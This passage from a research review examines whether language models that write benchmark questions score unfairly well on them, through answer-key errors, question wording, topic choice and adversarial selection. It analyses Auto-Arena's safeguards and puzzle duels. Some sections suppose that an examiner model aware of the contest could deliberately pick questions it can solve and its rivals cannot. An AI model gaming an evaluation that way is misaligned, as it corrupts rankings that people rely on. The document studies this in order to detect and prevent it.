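Real models' errors are not independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to four-option questions on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against the 33% expected from random guessing. To include this in the example, let *x* be the number of questions that both models get wrong, and *m* the share of those on which they give the same wrong answer:

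B's score = 60 + *x* + *mx*

If the two models' errors are independent, *x* is 4, and raising *m* from a third to 60% lifts B's score only from 65 to 66. Whether the models miss the same questions affects the score much more. If B misses exactly the 20 questions that A misses, *x* is 20 and, with *m* at 60%, B scores 92. A's unearned lead is then 8 points, compared with 34 when the errors are independent.

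Kim and colleagues also replaced the true answer key with one model's answers, using the most accurate model from each developer in turn. Models less accurate than the one that supplied the key scored too high, especially those from the same developer, because the key marked their shared errors as correct. More accurate models scored too low. An examiner's faulty key can therefore favour other models from its developer as well as the examiner itself, and penalise more accurate models. But accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when they came from different developers, so an examiner's closest rivals may lose less than the example with independent errors suggests.

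The examples so far assume that the examiner always repeats its answers, but most models vary from one attempt to the next. Yuan and colleagues prove that self-written keys still raise scores on average. If model *i* gives answer *y* with probability *p*ᵢ(*y*), its chance of matching a key it wrote is the sum of *p*ᵢ(*y*)² over all possible answers, and its chance of matching a key written by model *j* is the sum of *p*ᵢ(*y*)*p*ⱼ(*y*). On average across a group, a model is at least as likely to match its own key as one from a randomly chosen member of the group. The difference is half the average squared gap between the models' answer probabilities, which can't be negative.

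The proof doesn't guarantee a gain for every examiner. Suppose A answers 12 to a problem in 60% of attempts and 14 in the rest. It matches its own key with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. B answers 12 in 90% of attempts and 14 in 10%, so it matches A's key with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. On this question, A's key favours B. An examiner gains most from its own mistakes when it makes them consistently.

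Wrong answer keys are common enough to matter. Yuan and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini check the keys that seven models wrote for their own mathematics questions. It judged 87.7% of the answers correct on average, ranging from 81.9% for Qwen-Plus to 92.7% for QwQ-32B.

### How much each cause contributes

Yuan and colleagues estimated the contributions of wording, subject and answer key separately. In each test, they started with a human-written exam, had the examiner supply one of these, and measured how much the examiner's score rose relative to the reference models' scores.

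- **Wording:** The examiner rewrote the human questions in its own words, and the human answer key stayed the same.
- **Subject:** The examiner wrote the questions, but o3-mini reworded them and supplied the answers. It stood in for human annotators, whom the team considered impractical for so many experiments.
- **Answer key:** The questions stayed as humans had written them, and the examiner's answers became the key.

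| What the examiner supplied | Mathematics | Language understanding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording | 0.0205 | 0.0061 |
| Subject | 0.0247 | 0.0077 |
| Answer key | 0.0921 | 0.0545 |
| All three | 0.1032 | 0.0575 |

The answer key has by far the largest effect in both fields. In mathematics, its effect is almost four times that of the subject and more than four times that of the wording. The difference between the subject and wording effects is small, and the estimates have no confidence intervals, so it is uncertain which of the two is larger.

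In mathematics, the three parts of the bias sum to 0.1373, a third more than the 0.1032 that Yuan and colleagues measured when the examiner supplied everything. Their published percentages, which attribute 67% of the bias in mathematics to the answer key, are shares of this larger sum. As a share of the measured total, the answer key would account for 89%, but the three shares would then add up to 133%. The effects evidently overlap. One possible reason is that an examiner makes more mistakes on human questions than on its own, since it can avoid writing questions that are too hard for it. If so, the answer-key test exaggerates how much wrong keys matter in an exam that the examiner writes from scratch.

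The figure for subject is the least certain of the three. Because the examiner chose the questions freely, the figure includes any benefit from avoiding difficult questions as well as any benefit from favourite topics. It also depends on o3-mini's answers being right. Two of the seven examiners, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, come from the same developer as o3-mini, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that models from the same developer are more likely to make the same mistakes. If they do, o3-mini's answer key would favour those two examiners, and part of the apparent effect of subject would come from errors in the key.

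These proportions apply only to exams with an answer key. Xu and colleagues scored translations without a reference translation, so a wrong key could not have helped the examiner. They found advantages with an independent scoring program, up to 0.30 of a rank on GPT-4.1's most similar texts, and these must have come from the texts.

### Questions chosen because a model fails them

Selection can also lower the examiner's score. In the earlier example, two models each miss 20 out of 100 questions independently. If the test keeps only the 20 that A misses, A scores zero, while B gets 16 right and scores 80%.

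Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found this effect in human-written tests. They used AFLite, which trains simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of the questions and removes the questions these classifiers reliably get right. They filtered four datasets with each of 18 models in turn. Almost every model ranked several places lower on tests filtered with that same model. The only exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall, and no model rose. In the two datasets with several human labels per question, filtering with stronger models also left more questions on which the annotators disagreed. Keeping only hard questions can therefore raise the share of questions whose correct answer is in doubt.

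The effect is larger when the question writer searches for a model's weaknesses. In *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts*, Zouhar, Xu and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a text and revise it over ten steps, using a target model's translation at each step. They kept the version that the target translated worst. On a scale where 100 is a perfect translation, Google's Gemma 3 averaged 54.6 on texts aimed at it and between 64.9 and 68.9 on texts aimed at one of three other systems. Targeting Gemma 3 also reversed its ranking against Google Translate, from a win of 89.3 to 85.6 on ordinary texts to a loss of 54.6 to 60.4 on the texts aimed at it.

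Selecting failures alone lowered scores much less. The researchers generated texts without showing the writer any translations, then kept the one in every ten that Gemma 3 translated worst. Gemma 3 averaged 74.9 on these texts, compared with 75.7 to 77.6 on texts chosen the same way for the other systems. Most of the 10-point drop in the main experiment therefore came from repeatedly probing the target.

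Zouhar and colleagues also tried different models as the writer, including three that served as translators in the same experiment. They found no clear bias for or against the model that wrote the texts. The model whose translations guided the search was penalized, regardless of which model wrote the texts. An examiner that tests draft questions on itself and keeps the ones it fails both writes the questions and guides the search, so it can lower its own rank.

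## How large the bias is, and where studies find none

Most of the evidence that examiners favour themselves comes from two studies, one of exams with an answer key and one of translation. Several other studies looked for the bias and found none. The results differ partly because people or programs had checked the exams' answers in some of the studies that found no bias. Some of those studies were also too small to detect the bias that would remain after such a check.

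### Exams with an answer key

Across the seven models that Yuan and colleagues tested, self-bias averaged 10.3% of the reference models' average score in mathematics and 5.8% in language understanding. If the reference models average 60%, a model that writes the questions gains about 6 points in mathematics and 3.5 in language understanding, enough to change the ranking of closely matched models.

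Yuan and colleagues then repeated the measurement on a larger scale. They added nine reference models and a third subject, commonsense reasoning, and averaged over 1,000 random selections of examiners and reference models. They also compared two ways of writing exams. In AttrPrompt, the examiner lists attributes such as topic and writes questions to fit random combinations of them. BenchMaker also starts from attributes, but the examiner corrects its answers step by step and compares conflicting ones.

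| Subject | Self-bias with BenchMaker | Self-bias with AttrPrompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 0.121 | 0.143 |
| Language understanding | 0.080 | 0.115 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 0.110 | 0.109 |

The bias appeared in all six cases and averaged 0.113. It was larger with AttrPrompt than with BenchMaker in two of the three subjects, as one would expect if BenchMaker's corrections remove some wrong answers from the key. But BenchMaker also controls difficulty and variety, so the comparison can't show which feature made the difference. The 1,000 selections are not 1,000 independent measurements, because they all drew on the same seven examiners.

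### Translation and chat

In Xu and colleagues' translation exam, three models each gained an advantage from writing the texts to be translated into English. The advantage was 0.09 to 0.24 of a rank when an independent program scored the translations, and 0.26 to 0.55 when the model that wrote the texts also judged them. A gain of 0.12 of a rank is equivalent to overtaking one rival on 12 of every 100 texts. Gemini's advantage from writing alone is uncertain because the paper reports it as both 0.12 and 0.17.

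These averages combine languages with very different results. The table shows each model's advantage when it was both examiner and judge, and includes a second experiment in which the examiners wrote prompts for a chatbot. A positive number means the exam favoured the model that wrote it.

| Exam | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bemba to English | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
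| Aymara to English | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Luo to English | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Kurdish to English | −0.01 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| English to Bemba | 0.15 | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| English to Aymara | −0.02 | 0.09 | −0.07 |
| Chat in English | 0.02 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Chat in Korean | −0.07 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Chat in Bemba | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The bias is strong when the examiner writes in a language with little training text, and small when it writes English text to be translated. Xu and colleagues attribute this difference to proficiency. They argue that all three models write varied English, but that each writes in its own, narrower way in languages where it is less proficient. As evidence, they measured distinct words as a share of all words. The three examiners' averages were within 0.2 standard deviations of each other in English, but 0.66 to 1.49 apart in the languages with little training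 text.

However, reversing the direction of translation also changes the language the models answer in. A judge that can't tell good Bemba from bad would rank the translations almost at random, which would hide any advantage. The chat results are evidence against this explanation, at least if the models answered in the language of the prompt, because Gemini and Claude had a larger advantage in Bemba than in English.

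Proficiency doesn't explain GPT-4.1's results in chat. Xu and colleagues describe the chat bias as near zero in English and Korean, but GPT-4.1's advantage was about 0.2 of a rank in all three languages. That advantage may come from GPT-4.1's judging, since the chat experiment had no independent scorer. Xu and colleagues mark none of these chat figures as statistically significant.

For Claude, the difference between translating into English and translating from English into the low-resource languages comes almost entirely from judging. When the independent program judged, Claude's advantage was 0.09 into English and 0.08 out of English. When Claude only judged, using human-written texts, it rated itself 0.30 of a rank higher than the other judges did for translations into English and 0.10 lower for translations out of English.

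### A swap that found no advantage

*ProMQA* (Hasegawa, Imrattanatrai and colleagues, 2024) tested models on questions about cooking videos, such as whether the cook had skipped a step in the recipe. GPT-4o wrote 500 questions for the main test, and human annotators kept 401 of them and added correct answers that GPT-4o had missed. GPT-4o also graded the models' answers, but it came second with a score of 40.4, behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 44.1.

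In a smaller, direct test for bias, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote questions and answered both sets. A person checked the questions, and the researchers graded the answers by hand.

| Questions written by | GPT-4o's score | Gemini 1.5 Pro's score | GPT-4o's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 14.0 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.4 | 12.7 | 23.7 |

GPT-4o's lead was smaller on its own questions. By the two-model calculation, the combined own-question advantage is 8.8 − 23.7 = −14.9 points, so on average each model did about 7 points worse on its own questions than would be expected on a fair exam. Hasegawa and colleagues conclude there is no sign of bias.

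The test was small. The four scores correspond exactly to 57 questions by GPT-4o and 55 by Gemini, which are also the numbers that would remain from 80 drafts each at the published approval rates. With that many questions, the 95% confidence interval for the combined advantage runs from about −36 to 6 points, so a large advantage is unlikely, but one of 3 points per model is possible.

Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that the examiners had no advantage because they wrote the questions from text descriptions but had to answer them from video. A model that reads in the description that the cook forgot the sugar can write a correct answer to a question it would get wrong from the video alone. They did not test this explanation. Doing so would require giving the contestants the text descriptions too.

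### Puzzles by a sibling and puzzles of one's own

The same-developer test in *The Token Games* is larger and uses models from 2026. It covers 9,231 attempts by 18 models at valid puzzles. Models had an advantage of half a percentage point on puzzles written by a model from the same developer (odds ratio 1.03). Shuffling the developer labels produced an effect at least as large 87% of the time (*p* = 0.87).

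Despite the thousands of attempts, this estimate isn't very precise. If the shuffled results follow a bell curve, a *p*-value of 0.87 implies a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of roughly 0.7 to 1.5. Opponents solved 77.4% of valid puzzles, and an odds ratio of 1.5 would raise that to about 84%, so the test can't rule out an advantage of several percentage points. It also covers only sibling models, because no model faced its own puzzles in a duel.

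On the second attempt without notes, 16 of the 18 models solved their own puzzles more often than their opponents had. The exceptions were GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.2. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 77.4% of its own puzzles, while its opponents solved 85.0% of them. These rates don't account for each model's ability, but another part of the data allows a fair comparison for one of the models.

After the duels, three models attempted the valid puzzles of all 18 proposers under the same conditions. GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.8 27B had not competed, but Grok 4 Fast had, so it also attempted its own puzzles. The table shows how often each of the three solved Grok 4 Fast's puzzles, those of its sibling Grok 4.20, and those of GLM-5.2, which were about equally hard for the two models that had not competed.

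| Puzzles written by | GPT-5.4 Nano | Qwen3.8 27B | Grok 4 Fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | 94% | 87% | 74% |
| Grok 4.20 | 90% | 83% | 66% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 94% | 90% | 92% |

Grok 4 Fast did 18 points better on its own puzzles than on GLM's, while the two outsiders did less than 2 points better on average. Its own-question advantage is therefore about 16 points, far more than chance would produce with around 500 puzzles in each set. Grok 4 Fast's own puzzles were the only ones on which it beat Qwen, and it did worse than Qwen on those of all 17 other proposers. It had no such advantage on Grok 4.20's puzzles, so testing a model on a sibling's questions can miss a large advantage on its own.

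A program checked every solution in this comparison, so a faulty answer key can't have caused the advantage. It probably came from selecting puzzles that the model that wrote them could solve. This is evidence about one model, and the advantage did not affect the tournament's ranking.

### Rankings that agree with human exams

Other studies compare the whole ranking of models on model-written questions with their ranking on human-written ones. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025), 13 models wrote exams from supplied documents, then took the exams without seeing the documents. On multiple-choice questions, the ranking from Llama-4-Maverick's exam had a correlation of 0.92 with the ranking from human-written questions. The correlation was 0.25 for the exam written by the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

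As with Auto-Arena's ranking, a high correlation does not rule out considerable bias. Self-enhancement bias could have raised Llama-4-Maverick by four places among the 13 models, and the correlation could still have reached 0.92.

The human questions were not entirely neutral, because Llama-4-Maverick had reworded most of them to make sense without the documents and had written the incorrect answer options. Any benefit it gained from its own wording would then appear in both exams and cancel out. Majurski and Matuszek report that the results hardly changed when two other models did the rewording.

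A low correlation between the model rankings from a model-written exam and a human-written one isn't evidence of self-enhancement bias, because the exams can differ for many other reasons. Majurski and Matuszek also had gpt-oss-120b write questions from textbooks on six of the subjects in MMLU-Pro. It was not one of the models tested, so its questions could not give it an advantage, yet the ranking they produced correlated only 0.83 with the ranking from the human-written test.

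An examiner can also rewrite existing questions, which gives it less control over the subject. In *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o alter 500 MATH questions, give them to six models including itself, and grade the answers. All six scored lower than on the original questions. GPT-4o fell from 55.3% to 44.4%, and the runner-up, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fell from 45.4% to 30.3%. GPT-4o stayed in first place, and its lead grew from 9.9 points to 14.1.

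When GPT-4o altered the questions, its own score fell by 0.44 in log-odds, while the other five models' scores fell by 0.65 on average. If its score had fallen by 0.65 too, it would have scored about 39%, so its advantage from writing the alterations could be as much as 5 points. With only 500 questions, a difference of this size could be due to chance. It could also be due to memorisation, since a rival that had seen the original questions in training would lose more when they were altered.

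The order did change on DepthQA, a set of questions about science and engineering. Llama 3.1 70B led GPT-4o by 0.990 to 0.989 on the original questions, and GPT-4o led by 0.987 to 0.959 on the versions it wrote. Only the second gap is large enough to be meaningful, and GPT-4o's grading may have contributed to it as much as its questions did.

### Why the findings differ

The answer key is the best-tested explanation. Yuan and colleagues had examiners supply only the key to human-written questions, and this produced most of the bias. The effects of wording and subject added up to 0.045 in mathematics and 0.014 in language understanding. With reference models averaging 60%, an examiner with a perfect key would gain about 2.7 points in mathematics and 0.8 in language understanding.

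Small studies can't detect advantages of that size. An evaluator would need about 5,100 questions on each exam to tell a score of 62.7% from one of 60% with the usual 80% power. *ProMQA*, in which people checked the answers, and Chen and Liu's test of software version rules, in which two programs computed them, found no bias. Both had about 60 questions per examiner, so their results are compatible with those of Yuan and colleagues. A larger exam makes the measurement more precise but doesn't remove the bias. The self-bias stayed at 0.021 when Yuan and colleagues quadrupled the number of questions in an exam that pooled several examiners' work.

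An exam can favor the model that wrote it even when the answer key is correct. Xu and colleagues found an advantage in translation, where there was no key, and Grok 4 Fast had an advantage on puzzles with machine-checked solutions. The models that wrote puzzles were free to choose their material. In the translation exam, the prompts set each text's topic, length and style but left the content to the examiner. In *ProMQA*, the researchers chose the video, the recipe and the type of question. Tighter limits on the examiner's choices may reduce the bias, but nobody in these studies varied only those limits.

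Writing questions from documents might help in a similar way, since the examiner can copy the answer from the text instead of relying on memory. Majurski and Matuszek checked 120 of gpt-oss-120b's questions by hand and found both question and answer fully correct in 111 cases. That 7.5% error rate is lower than the 12.3% that o3-mini found in Yuan and colleagues' mathematics answer keys, but the subjects, examiners and checkers all differ. The document did not fully support 16 of the 120 questions, often because the examiner had added correct information of its own.

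Xu and colleagues argue that a strong model can safely examine much weaker ones. Their three examiners each ranked Gemma3-27B, Mistral-Large-2411 and Qwen3-32B in Bemba, and all three produced the same order, with neighbours at least 0.47 of a rank apart. But none of the examiners competed in this test, so it shows that they agree about other models but doesn't show that a gap in ability reduces self-enhancement bias. A wide gap does protect the ranking, because an advantage of a quarter of a rank can't overcome a difference of half a rank, though the examiner's own score may still be too high.

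The models in the two main positive studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may write more accurate answer keys. *The Token Games* suggests that errors remain common when models try to write hard questions. GPT-5.5 supplied a wrong solution to 9.7% of its own puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 10.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 to 3.6%. The tournament's program rejected these puzzles, but the wrong solutions would have gone into the answer key in an exam without such a check.

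## Hiding the contest from the examiner and not limiting it to questions it can solve

An organiser worried about wrong answers can tell the examiner to ask only questions it can answer. Bai and colleagues used this rule for their 2023 exam. But if the examiner also competes, the rule steers it towards questions on which it will score well. Auto-Arena therefore leaves out the rule and also does not tell the examiner that it will compete.

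### An examiner that knows the answers

Bai and colleagues adopted the rule because they wanted a reliable judge. In a pilot study, GPT-4 marked 100 answers by LLaMA-13B, a small open model from Meta, to questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They counted 18 of GPT-4's verdicts as wrong and blamed gaps in its knowledge. The true number may be lower. In one of the two errors they describe, the question was when two-dollar bills stopped being made. LLaMA answered 1966, and GPT-4 marked this wrong because production had never officially ended. The dataset's answer key also lists the bill as a current denomination.

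One solution is to let the judge choose the questions. In one study, GPT-4 wrote 10,000 questions, ten in each of 1,000 subjects. The prompt asked for questions that show a comprehensive understanding of the subject and included the rule "Ensure that you can confidently answer the questions you are proposing." GPT-4 then graded eight other models and was allowed to treat its own answers as correct. Human experts checked its answers to 100 of the questions and found no mistakes, but with a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be as high as 3.6%.

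This is a good result, but it may not be due to the rule. Bai and colleagues had no comparison set of questions written without it. The pilot isn't a direct comparison either, because it counted wrong verdicts on other people's questions, while the later check counted wrong answers to GPT-4's own. Many of GPT-4's questions were general, such as how towing capacity affects a truck's performance, and it might have written similar ones without the rule. The rule is also only a request. Some puzzle contests require the author to supply a working solution, but here nothing stops an examiner from including a question that it wrongly judges it can answer.

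GPT-4 wrote the exam but did not take it. Bai and colleagues warn that relying on one examiner is hardly fair, especially when the examiner is also being tested. The experts' check suggests that GPT-4 would have answered nearly every question correctly if it had competed, largely because it was free to choose the questions.

The exam was also easy for the best contestants. ChatGPT got full marks on 99.3% of the questions and Vicuna-13B on 96.5%, although GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT's answer in 68% of direct comparisons. Lenient grading may have contributed to these scores as much as easy questions did. Either way, GPT-4 could have beaten ChatGPT by at most 0.7 percentage points, so the scores would have hidden most of any advantage GPT-4 had.

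### How Auto-Arena runs a contest

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues released Auto-Arena as a preprint, *Auto Arena of LLMs*, in 2024 and published a revised version at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2025.

The examiner writes questions in eight categories: writing, role play, extracting information from a text, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and the humanities. For each category, the prompt contains one example and an instruction to write varied, difficult queries that a user might send to a chat assistant. Each pair of contestants debates 40 questions, five from each category.

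A debate has three rounds, and a random draw decides which contestant is A and which is B.

1. A answers the examiner's question. B criticises the answer and asks a follow-up question, which A answers.
2. The contestants swap roles, so B answers the examiner's question and A criticises and follows up.
3. A criticises B's earlier answers and asks another follow-up. B answers it, then criticises A and asks one in return. A answers last.

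The system cuts off any reply that exceeds a word limit, partly because judges tend to prefer longer answers.

The five highest-ranked models outside both contestants' families then judge the whole debate. Each names a winner or declares a draw, then reads the other judges' reasons and may change its vote. The majority decides the result. Zhao and colleagues found that this discussion raised the chance of two judges agreeing from 53% to 64%.

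For mathematics, coding and reasoning, the best-performing judge also writes a reference answer. In the preprint, the strongest model in the current ranking wrote it, and that model could be one of the debaters. A GPT-4 model wrote the questions for that tournament and GPT-4-Turbo competed in it, so one developer's models could have written both the question and the reference answer while also competing. The published version prevents this and also removes the largest cause of bias that Yuan and colleagues found, an answer key written by a competing examiner.

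Zhao and colleagues added two safeguards for the questions. They do not tell the examiner that it will compete in the tournament, and they do not ask it to write only questions it can solve. They present the second safeguard as a correction to the rule used by Bai and colleagues.

The prompt is less clear than this description. One of its rules is that a query "can be answered by the chatbot itself without additional inputs." This probably means that the query shouldn't depend on a missing file or passage. But the examiner is also a chatbot, and it may interpret the rule as a request for questions that a model like itself can answer. If so, it would leave out questions it judges too hard, which is what Zhao and colleagues wanted to avoid. The rule is still weaker than the one Bai and colleagues used, which requires the examiner to be confident of the answer. An organiser could avoid the ambiguity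 by asking that each question contain all the information needed to answer it. The published prompt also refers to six rules but lists only five, so one may be missing.

### How much the follow-up questions dilute the examiner's influence

Zhao and colleagues argue that the debate itself reduces the bias, because the contestants write most of the questions. Each debate has one question from the examiner and two follow-ups from each contestant. Only two of the contestants' six answers are to the examiner's question. If the examiner's advantage affected only its answer to its own question, and the judges weighted all answers equally, the debate would cut the advantage to a third.

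The real reduction is probably smaller. Contestants are prompted to base follow-ups on variations of the opponent's last answer, or on the reasons behind it, so the debate usually stays on the examiner's topic. One debate was about how many ways the letters of "LETTER" can be arranged. Yi-34B-Chat got it wrong. Claude-3-Haiku pointed out the errors and asked the same question about "BANANA", and Yi made a similar mistake. If an examiner had set the first question because of its own strength in counting problems, the follow-up would have tested the same strength. A bad first answer also gives the opponent something to criticise for the rest of the debate.

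Zhao and colleagues measured how the debate affects the overall ranking of nine models. The ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena was 91.67% with the full procedure and 86.67% when the judges saw only the first answers. This difference is modest, since swapping three pairs of neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking of nine would lower the coefficient by the same amount. The improvement also doesn't show whether the debate reduces self-enhancement bias, because follow-up questions could improve a ranking just by giving the judges more evidence. Running the examiner swap with and without the follow-ups would show whether it does.

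### What the swap test shows

Zhao and colleagues did run one swap with the full debate, in the small trial where GPT-4-Turbo won 80.00% of the time on its own 30 mathematics questions and 76.92% of the time on Claude-3-Haiku's. These percentages are consistent with 24 wins in 30 debates on its own questions and, leaving out four draws, 20 wins in 26 on Claude-3-Haiku's.

The difference is 3.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −18.5 to 24.7), or 32 Elo points (about −190 to 254). The result is therefore compatible with no bias, a large bias, or exams that disadvantage the models that wrote them.

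Zhao and colleagues instead reasoned that if the bias is low, the weaker model should lose even on its own questions, and Haiku did lose. But Haiku would have won only if changing the examiner had cut GPT-4-Turbo's win rate from 80% to below 50%, so a combined advantage of 25 points would have passed this test. The swap shows that changing the examiner did not reverse the ranking of two very unequal models, which is much weaker than showing that the bias is small.

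Even the estimated difference of 32 Elo points would matter for closely matched models. If it is real and each examiner accounts for half of it, then whenever two models are less than 16 points apart, the one that writes the questions will come out ahead.

Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo and Haiku debate 30 human-written mathematics questions, taken from MT-Bench (a set of expert-written prompts), a school competition and college entrance exams. They did this to check that model-written questions give similar results to real ones, and the human-written set can also serve as a neutral exam for the swap. GPT-4-Turbo won 75.86% of the time, which fits 22 wins in 29 decided debates. Its win rate was 4.1 points higher on its own questions than on the human-written ones, while Haiku's was 1.1 points lower on its own. Each difference has a margin of error of more than 20 points, so even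 its direction is uncertain. Both models may also have seen some of the human-written questions in training.

A larger swap would have been affordable. Detecting a difference of 3.1 points with the usual 80% power takes about 2,800 decided debates on each exam. Zhao and colleagues estimate that each question costs 22 cents if every debater and judge costs as much as GPT-4o, so both exams would cost about $1,200. The same test should also cover writing and role play, where an examiner's style can matter more than in mathematics.

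Even a precise swap would measure only the bias that remains with every safeguard in place. An evaluator would have to remove the safeguards one at a time to find out what each contributes.

### Whether hiding the contest helps

Hiding the contest from the examiner has no drawback, and it guards against the examiner favoring itself. Claude-3-Haiku's question about "BANANA" shows that a model can exploit an opponent's weakness when told to. An examiner that knew it would compete might do this from the start, by choosing questions that it could answer and its rivals could not.

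It is hard to write a question on demand that only one of two models can solve. In *Ask-E*, Pratt, Park and colleagues (2026) asked five models to write such questions in mathematics for pairs of other models. Before writing each question, the model put four trial questions to both models in the pair and saw summaries of their answers. Each of the five made 1,900 attempts across 190 pairs, and the best succeeded 44.9% of the time. Results for each pair were published only for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which succeeded most often when one model in the pair was large and the other small, and least often when both were large.

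An examiner could cheat even with a success rate below 50%. If it could write one question in ten that it could solve and an equally good rival couldn't, and the rest favoured neither, it would lead by 10 points. However, *Ask-E* counts a question as a success whichever solver gets it right, so it doesn't measure how well a model can favour a chosen side. Auto-Arena's examiner also can't test its rivals first. Deliberate favouritism is therefore possible, but it is probably hard to make questions favour the intended side, especially against a close rival.

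Hiding the contest has one main weakness, which is that most known causes of the bias don't depend on intent. Yuan and colleagues point out that people also tend to do better on tests they wrote themselves. A model that often asks about cryptography will do so whether or not it expects to compete, and will make the same mistakes in its answer key. Xu and colleagues attribute the bias in their translation exam partly to implicit stylistic tendencies, which persisted even though the prompts controlled for variety. Auto-Arena's prompt also asks for variety, but that may not remove an examiner's habits.

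Some evidence suggests that Auto-Arena's questions have a recognisable character. Zhao and colleagues showed two volunteers a mix of model-written and human-written mathematics questions and asked which were which. Both volunteers said they couldn't tell for almost half of them, and the researchers concluded that people most likely can't distinguish the two kinds. The first volunteer's results fit this conclusion, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers on the rest. But the second volunteer's percentages correspond to 23 right answers and 7 wrong ones, and random guessing would do that well less than 1% of the time. This volunteer may have noticed the wording or the choice of topics, which hiding the contest from the examiner wouldn't change.

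Hiding the contest may also stop working over time. The prompt already reveals that the queries are for a chat assistant. The Auto-Arena paper has been public since 2024, so a newer model may have been trained on text about the tournament and could recognise the prompt. The contest can't be hidden at all in designs where contestants openly set problems for each other.

No published experiment appears to compare an examiner that has been told it will compete with one that hasn't. The closest is a smaller exam with several examiners, for which Bai and colleagues wrote a prompt requesting questions that would be harder for famous AI systems, such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, to handle. ChatGPT was both an examiner and a contestant, although no model answered its own questions. On Claude's questions, ChatGPT and Bard each got full marks 41% of the time and Vicuna 42%, so being named in the prompt did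 not obviously lower ChatGPT's score. But this is weak evidence, because there was no comparison set of questions from a prompt that didn't name ChatGPT.

A simple experiment could test whether hiding the contest matters. The examiner would write one set of questions with Auto-Arena's usual prompt and another with an added sentence saying that it will be ranked on the results. It would then debate the same rivals on both sets, before judges who don't know which set a question came from. If knowing about the contest raised its win rate from 75% to 80%, about 1,100 decided debates per set would usually be enough to detect the change. Two other models would also debate both sets, to show whether the second set just favours stronger models. A third set, written with the added sentence and a request to be fair, would test whether telling the examiner about the contest and asking for fairness works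 as well as hiding the contest.

Organisers can also limit what the examiner can do, which works regardless of what it knows. *SOMA* (2026), a test of how well models understand first-person video, used Gemini 2.5 Flash as both examiner and contestant. Gemini only filled in fixed question templates, and predefined rules derived the correct and incorrect answer options from existing video annotations. This left little room for Gemini's style and gave it no control over the answer key. The researchers also removed questions that Gemini and at least one of three other models answered correctly without the video. This stops Gemini from benefiting from questions it can guess, but could also put it at a disadvantage against models that took no part in the filtering. Such templates suit questions about labelled video much better than requests for a story or an essay.

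### Whether dropping the solvability rule helps

Without the solvability rule, the examiner is not told to select questions by its own ability, so the exam can be harder and include questions the examiner would get wrong. Zhao and colleagues criticise the earlier design because requiring the examiner to be able to answer its own questions limits their complexity.

But a model may keep to questions it can solve even when it isn't told to. Zhao and colleagues print two mathematics questions as examples. One asks for the solution of d*y*/d*x* + 2*y* = e^(−2*x*) with *y*(0) = 1, and the other asks for the integral of (*x*² + 2*x* + 2)/(*x*³ + 3*x*² + 3*x* + 1). Both are ordinary calculus exercises, although the prompt demands complicated and difficult questions. Zhao and colleagues checked the mathematics, reasoning and coding questions by hand and found that all of them could be solved. So dropping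 the rule did not lead to impossible questions in these subjects, but nothing in the two examples suggests that the examiner went beyond its own ability. Zhao and colleagues did not compare exams written with and without the rule, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

The drawback is less certainty about who deserves to win. A judge who didn't choose the questions may not know the answers, as in the pilot study by Bai and colleagues. Suppose the judges pick the wrong winner in 18% of debates, whoever is debating. A model that deserves to win 80% of the time would then win only 69.2% of the time (0.82 × 80 + 0.18 × 20). A 5-point advantage on a model's own questions would appear as 3.2 points, and an evaluator would need more than twice as many debates to detect it.

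Random errors like these don't favour the examiner, and with enough debates they are unlikely to change the models' ranking. More debates would not remove a bias that comes from the choice of questions, so if the examiner competes, it makes sense to drop the rule and accept some extra random errors. If it doesn't compete, as in the main exam by Bai and colleagues, the rule makes the judging more reliable and gives no contestant a direct advantage, although the exam may be too easy.

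Errors in the reference answer are a greater concern because they systematically favor contestants that make the same mistakes as the judge that wrote it. Choosing judges from outside the contestants' model families reduces this risk, but accurate models from different developers also share many of their errors.

Pratt and colleagues replaced the examiner's confidence with a separate check. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved each final question three times, and the question counted only if all three answers agreed. Fewer than 1% of attempts failed this check, whichever model wrote the questions. Agreement shows that the solver is consistent, but it can give the same wrong answer three times. If the solver is also a contestant, the exam will tend to keep questions that model answers consistently, and its answers will become the answer key.

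## Open contests in which no model is scored on its own questions

Auto-Arena hides the contest from the examiner. An organiser can instead tell every model that it is competing, reward it for questions that its rivals get wrong, and give it no credit for answering its own. Mathematicians held contests like this in the sixteenth century. In 1535, Antonio Maria Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia to one. Each man left thirty problems with a notary, and whoever solved more of the other's within fifty days would win. Tartaglia quickly solved all thirty of Fior's problems, while Fior solved none of Tartaglia's.

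Under these rules, a side gains nothing by setting a problem it finds easy unless its rival finds it hard. A duel therefore tests each side's skill at both setting and solving problems, which makes the results harder to interpret when language models replace the mathematicians.

### Puzzle duels that require a working solution

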